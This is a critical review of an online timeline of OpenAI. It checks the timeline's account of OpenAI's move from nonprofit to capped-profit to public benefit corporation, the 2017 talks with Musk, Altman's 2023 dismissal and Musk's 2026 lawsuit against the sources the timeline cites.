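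A quick way to catch such cases is to find the latest publication date among a row's footnotes and treat anything about later events as uncited. This would miss some unsupported judgements, since some rows from before April 2026 refer to critics without naming any. The row on Apple's partnership with OpenAI mentions sceptical analysts and worried privacy advocates, and the row on the drug company Moderna mentions critics who doubt how much AI speeds up drug development. In both cases the only source is OpenAI's own page about the partnership, which is unlikely to include criticism of it. These additions make the rows sound less like press releases, but readers can't tell who made the criticisms or whether anyone did.

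## Can it be used to follow OpenAI's change from nonprofit to public benefit corporation?

The timeline can be used to follow the change from 2015 to 2019, but only partly after that. It includes most of the steps that turned OpenAI from a nonprofit into a capped-profit company. Its entries after 2023 leave out the two decisions that settled how much control the nonprofit would keep, and its summaries put the change in the wrong years.

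Readers can get the outline most quickly by sorting the table by event type and finding "Reorganization", which has three rows. In March 2017, Greg Brockman and other core staff conclude that OpenAI can't afford to stay a nonprofit. In March 2019 OpenAI announces OpenAI LP, and in October 2025 it completes the conversion. But most of the story is under other labels. The 2017 negotiations are under "Team discussion", Altman's dismissal is under "Team", and Musk's attempt to buy the nonprofit is under "Acquisition offer". Readers who want to know who controlled OpenAI, as well as what form it took, have to read the whole table in order.

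Two posts on OpenAI's website are the best first-hand checks on the timeline. OpenAI (2024) describes its dispute with Musk in twelve dated steps and includes many of the emails and text messages behind them. OpenAI (2023) is the board's announcement that it was dismissing Altman.

| Step | Date in the timeline | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for a nonprofit | 20–22 November 2015 | Altman's email of 20 November | Right |
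| Talks about a for-profit | July to late 2017 | Emails and messages from July to September | Last row out of order |
| Musk leaves the board | 20 February 2018 | His farewell meeting with staff that day | Right |
| Plan to cap returns | 25 March and 23 April 2018 | Only the compiled emails | Probably right |
| OpenAI LP | 11 March 2019 | OpenAI's chronology, which gives the month | Probably right |
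| Altman's dismissal | 18 November 2023 | The board's announcement of 17 November | One day late |
| Public benefit corporation | 28 October 2025 | Dated footnotes to two news reports | Probably right |

### From nonprofit to capped profit

In November 2015 Altman planned a Delaware nonprofit with a board made up of himself, Musk, Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders. Its bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. According to the timeline, Musk wanted the project to be independent of Y Combinator, Altman's startup accelerator, and suggested "revising incentive structures". In his email Musk wrote, "Probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit." A C corp is an ordinary American company, so the timeline's entry leaves out the earliest sign that Musk was open to a for-profit.

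The timeline follows the 2017 negotiations almost week by week. On 13 July Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, about a meeting in which Musk had said that a nonprofit was right early on but might no longer be. Eight days later Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and later turn into a government project. The timeline describes the last stage more mildly, as "potential government partnerships".

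The row for 4 September misstates the proposed split of power. It gives Musk a board majority, with a "minimum 3 seats, maximum 25% of the board". The text messages between Brockman and Zilis have "max(3 seats, 25% of seats)", which means whichever is larger. Musk would therefore get three seats on a board of seven and four on a board of sixteen. Three seats are a majority only on a board of five or fewer, and according to the messages, the board was expected to grow quickly to at least seven. Musk's majority would have been in shares, of which he wanted 50% to 60%.

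Musk wanted control of the board at the start. In an email of 13 September he proposed that investors in a round he would dominate appoint four directors, against three for Brockman, Sutskever and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. A week later Sutskever and Brockman objected by email that the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk ended the talks nine minutes later.

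The timeline covers this quarrel fairly but leaves out half of the objection. In the same email, the senders told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement and didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Sutskever was on the board that dismissed Altman six years later, so a reader looking for the background to that decision would want to know this.

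The table also omits Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., a public benefit corporation that Musk had his wealth manager register on 15 September 2017 as OpenAI's proposed new form. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation eight years later.

The order of the rows then becomes misleading. On 22 September Brockman and Sutskever agree to keep the nonprofit, but in the last row for 2017, dated only "late year", OpenAI's leaders and Musk decide on a for-profit. Someone reading in order would think they had changed their minds again. In OpenAI's chronology, the agreement on a for-profit came in the summer and Musk's demands in the early autumn, so the "late year" row belongs before the September ones.

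The timeline gives two explanations for Musk's departure in February 2018, as Naik noticed: a conflict of interest with Tesla, and OpenAI's "profit-driven direction". OpenAI's chronology adds a third, that Musk left because he had not gained control. The Tesla explanation has some first-hand support. By OpenAI's account, Musk told staff on 20 February that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla because he believed only Tesla could raise enough money.

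The explanation about profit has some truth to it, although it fits badly with Musk's own attempt to set up a for-profit. When he ended the talks in September, he complained that he was "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". He seems to have objected to other people using his donations to build a business, which is compatible with wanting a business of his own.

The timeline is most useful for the following year. On 25 March 2018 Zilis told Musk that OpenAI was exploring an investment with capped returns for large companies. In the same row she reminds him to formalise his resignation, so the paperwork came after the date the timeline gives for him "formally" leaving. On 23 April she reported a plan to sell equity with a fixed maximum return through a subsidiary, with a first round due in four to six weeks. Altman did not tell Musk that the round was complete until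 6 March 2019, five days before OpenAI announced OpenAI LP. OpenAI's chronology has nothing between Musk's departure and December 2018, so only the timeline shows how early the cap was part of the plan.

The table has less on what the cap meant for control. In October 2022 Altman told Musk that the structure also let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. The timeline doesn't mention this, though it was a remarkable power for a nonprofit to have over investors.

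### What the emails can show

Most of the rows on these years rely on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong compilation of emails, and on a March 2024 OpenAI post about Musk, which the timeline cites five times in the right place. The compiler, habryka, warned that AI assistance might have introduced errors and told readers to check the originals, but the timeline omits both the warning and the advice.

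The two sources are also less independent than they look. The compilation consisted of emails from the court case when a blog post, *In the beginning* (2024), quoted it on 16 November 2024. It later grew to include material that OpenAI had published in its own defence, such as the text messages behind the rows for 13 July and 4 September 2017, which are in OpenAI's December chronology. Those rows depend on what OpenAI chose to release, even though they cite a third party's post.

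The timeline cites that chronology only once, in the "Big picture" table, as the source for Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, although the chronology never mentions Microsoft's 2019 investment.

Emails like these are good evidence of what one person told another on a given day, but much weaker evidence of what the group agreed, because important conversations took place in meetings and on calls. In December 2018, Altman offered to discuss fundraising with Musk but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email", meaning fundraising and hardware. Many of the published emails also have blacked-out passages. Each side in a lawsuit looks for documents that help it, so an email's absence from the collection is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

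Some headings in OpenAI's chronology overstate what is in the documents under them. According to one heading, Musk demanded "absolute control", but this phrase comes from Sutskever and Brockman. In his own email, Musk asked for initial control, which would fall to about a quarter of the influence on a large board. The two sides disagreed about whether he would have given up control as planned, and the emails can't settle that.

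Musk says OpenAI deceived him. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he put in $38 million and accused Altman and his top deputy of turning to moneymaking behind his back. The timeline's rows for 2018 and 2019 count against the claim that this happened behind his back. Musk heard about capped returns a year before the public did, and Altman told him about the first investors before the announcement. His reply in March 2019 asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the for-profit.

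This does not show that Musk accepted everything that followed. The 2019 company had a cap on returns and a nonprofit in charge, so he could have tolerated it and still objected to a $20 billion valuation. He did object in October 2022, calling it a "bait and switch".

The timeline repeats that message too uncritically. It says Musk "points out" that he provided most of the seed funding and money for the "Series A and B rounds". According to OpenAI's own figures in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024), it had raised less than $45 million from Musk as a nonprofit and more than $90 million from other donors, so his share was less than a third. He may still have given most of the earliest money, but nonprofits don't have Series A and B rounds, which are stages of investment in a startup. The row also leaves out Altman's reply, which offered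 Musk equity that he had previously turned down.

### Altman's dismissal and return

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday, 17 November 2023. Many readers outside the United States learned of it the next day. DW's *Sam Altman* (2023), for example, is dated 18 November but refers to the board's statement on Friday. The timeline cites an Al Jazeera article without giving its date in the footnote, so an editor probably used the date of the coverage.

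The mistake then spread to the row on OpenAI's developer conference. That row gives a figure of twelve days, which can't have come from its two sources because both are from the day of the conference. The editor must have counted from the wrong date, most likely the one in the table.

The timeline's account of why the board dismissed Altman is a worse problem. According to the timeline, the board cited a loss of confidence "without specifying the nature of the concerns". The board did give a general reason in its announcement, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. The lack of examples became a serious weakness, but the timeline should tell readers that the complaint was about honesty.

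The timeline doesn't name the directors either (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner), or the two people who ran the company between Altman's firing and his return. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Mira Murati, interim chief executive until 19 November, pushed for Altman's return. Her successor, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing.

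These details matter for the timeline's boldest claim, that commercial stakeholders and not the nonprofit board "hold effective power over OpenAI's leadership decisions". The evidence for this claim is strong but limited. The board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman, but he was back within five days, and several of the directors who had voted against him resigned. Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars, was among those who pressed for his return.

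But Microsoft and the investors did not do this alone, because employees also revolted. Many of them had a financial interest in the company, but money may not have been their only motive. The board also lost Murati's support and could not satisfy Shear, though it had chosen them both. It might have done better if it had explained itself.

On 8 March 2024, the day it announced three new directors and Altman's return to the board, OpenAI published a summary of the law firm WilmerHale's review of the dismissal. The review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, though Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The first finding makes the crisis a poor test of whether a safety-minded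 board can resist commercial pressure, because the directors were not trying to stop a product or a deal. The second supports the timeline's view that legal authority was not enough. The timeline has a row for the new directors but doesn't mention the review.

A safer conclusion is that in November 2023 the board could not keep an unexplained dismissal in place when its staff and largest investor opposed it. One case can't show who holds power over leadership decisions in general.

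The timeline also attributes the crisis to "governance ambiguity" in the 2019 structure, but there was little ambiguity on paper. In its announcement, the board described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". The board's difficulty was that employees could leave, and the company would have been worth little without them.

### The restructuring and its missing steps

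According to the timeline, the crisis sped up a move to make OpenAI "a fully for-profit company", reducing the nonprofit board's formal control. The row's two sources cannot support this, because an editor had accessed them by 1 October 2024, before OpenAI published a plan. The claim also fits badly with the October 2025 row, in which the nonprofit keeps the right to appoint the board.

The timeline omits two events that explain the difference. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation that would run its own affairs. The nonprofit would receive shares and focus on charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. On 5 May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in control. Without these two events, a reader can't tell that OpenAI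 had planned to end the nonprofit's control and then reversed that decision.

The gap also makes the row on Musk's $97.4 billion bid of February 2025 hard to understand. According to the row, the bid complicated plans to "merge" OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit parts. The plan at the time was closer to the opposite, since it would have released the business from the nonprofit's control. The bid complicated that plan by putting a high price on what the nonprofit was being asked to give up.

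The row for 28 October 2025 is much better. It lists the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. It also lists Microsoft's 27% stake and its access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and it includes critics' doubts about the nonprofit's independence and the value put on its assets. It omits the owners of the other 47%, who were employees and other investors.

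The timeline is also vague about the cap on returns. It says the conversion "removes long-standing capital restrictions" but never states plainly that the cap ended and investors now hold ordinary shares. The cap was the main compromise of 2019, so its end was as important as the new legal name.

The summaries at the top of the page add to the confusion:

- **2019.** OpenAI "makes a transition" from a nonprofit to a for-profit model with capped returns. This is roughly right, though the nonprofit remained in control.
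- **2023.** OpenAI "transitions to a for-profit model" again, mainly to attract money from Microsoft. The table contradicts this, because in its row for 23 January 2023 OpenAI "remains a capped-profit company" under the nonprofit.
- **2025.** The summary covers Musk's bid, new models and infrastructure deals, but not the conversion to a public benefit corporation.

The summaries therefore record two changes to OpenAI's structure, one of which did not happen, and omit a third that did. The opening line still describes the company's 2019 structure. Readers with this question should skip the summaries and use the table.

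### Musk's lawsuit

The timeline covers the beginning of Musk's case against OpenAI well. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the suit in June, filed again in August and added Microsoft and Reid Hoffman as defendants in November. The page describes the August filing as an amended version of the first suit, but it was a new suit in federal court, and that is the case that went to trial.

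According to Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, the trial in Musk's case against OpenAI began on 27 April 2026, the same day an editor accessed the sources for the timeline's latest additions. The trial is too recent to count as an omission, but it affects the claim that the 2025 conversion "resolves" the tension over OpenAI's structure, because Musk was asking the court to undo the conversion. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed, and that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, more than the Foundation's whole stake was worth in October 2025.

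Musk lost on 18 May, when the nine jurors decided after two hours that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but OPB reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed his claims. The court also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI kept its new structure, but the case was decided on a deadline, so the verdict doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke a promise to Musk.

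The case has also produced documents from years for which the timeline records almost nothing about discussions inside OpenAI. Willison (2026) quoted a 1 October 2022 email in which Altman proposed to the board that OpenAI release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. Altman wanted to do this before Stability AI or another rival did, partly because it would make things "harder for new efforts to get funded". The timeline's only "Team discussion" row for 2022 is Musk's complaint about the valuation three weeks later.
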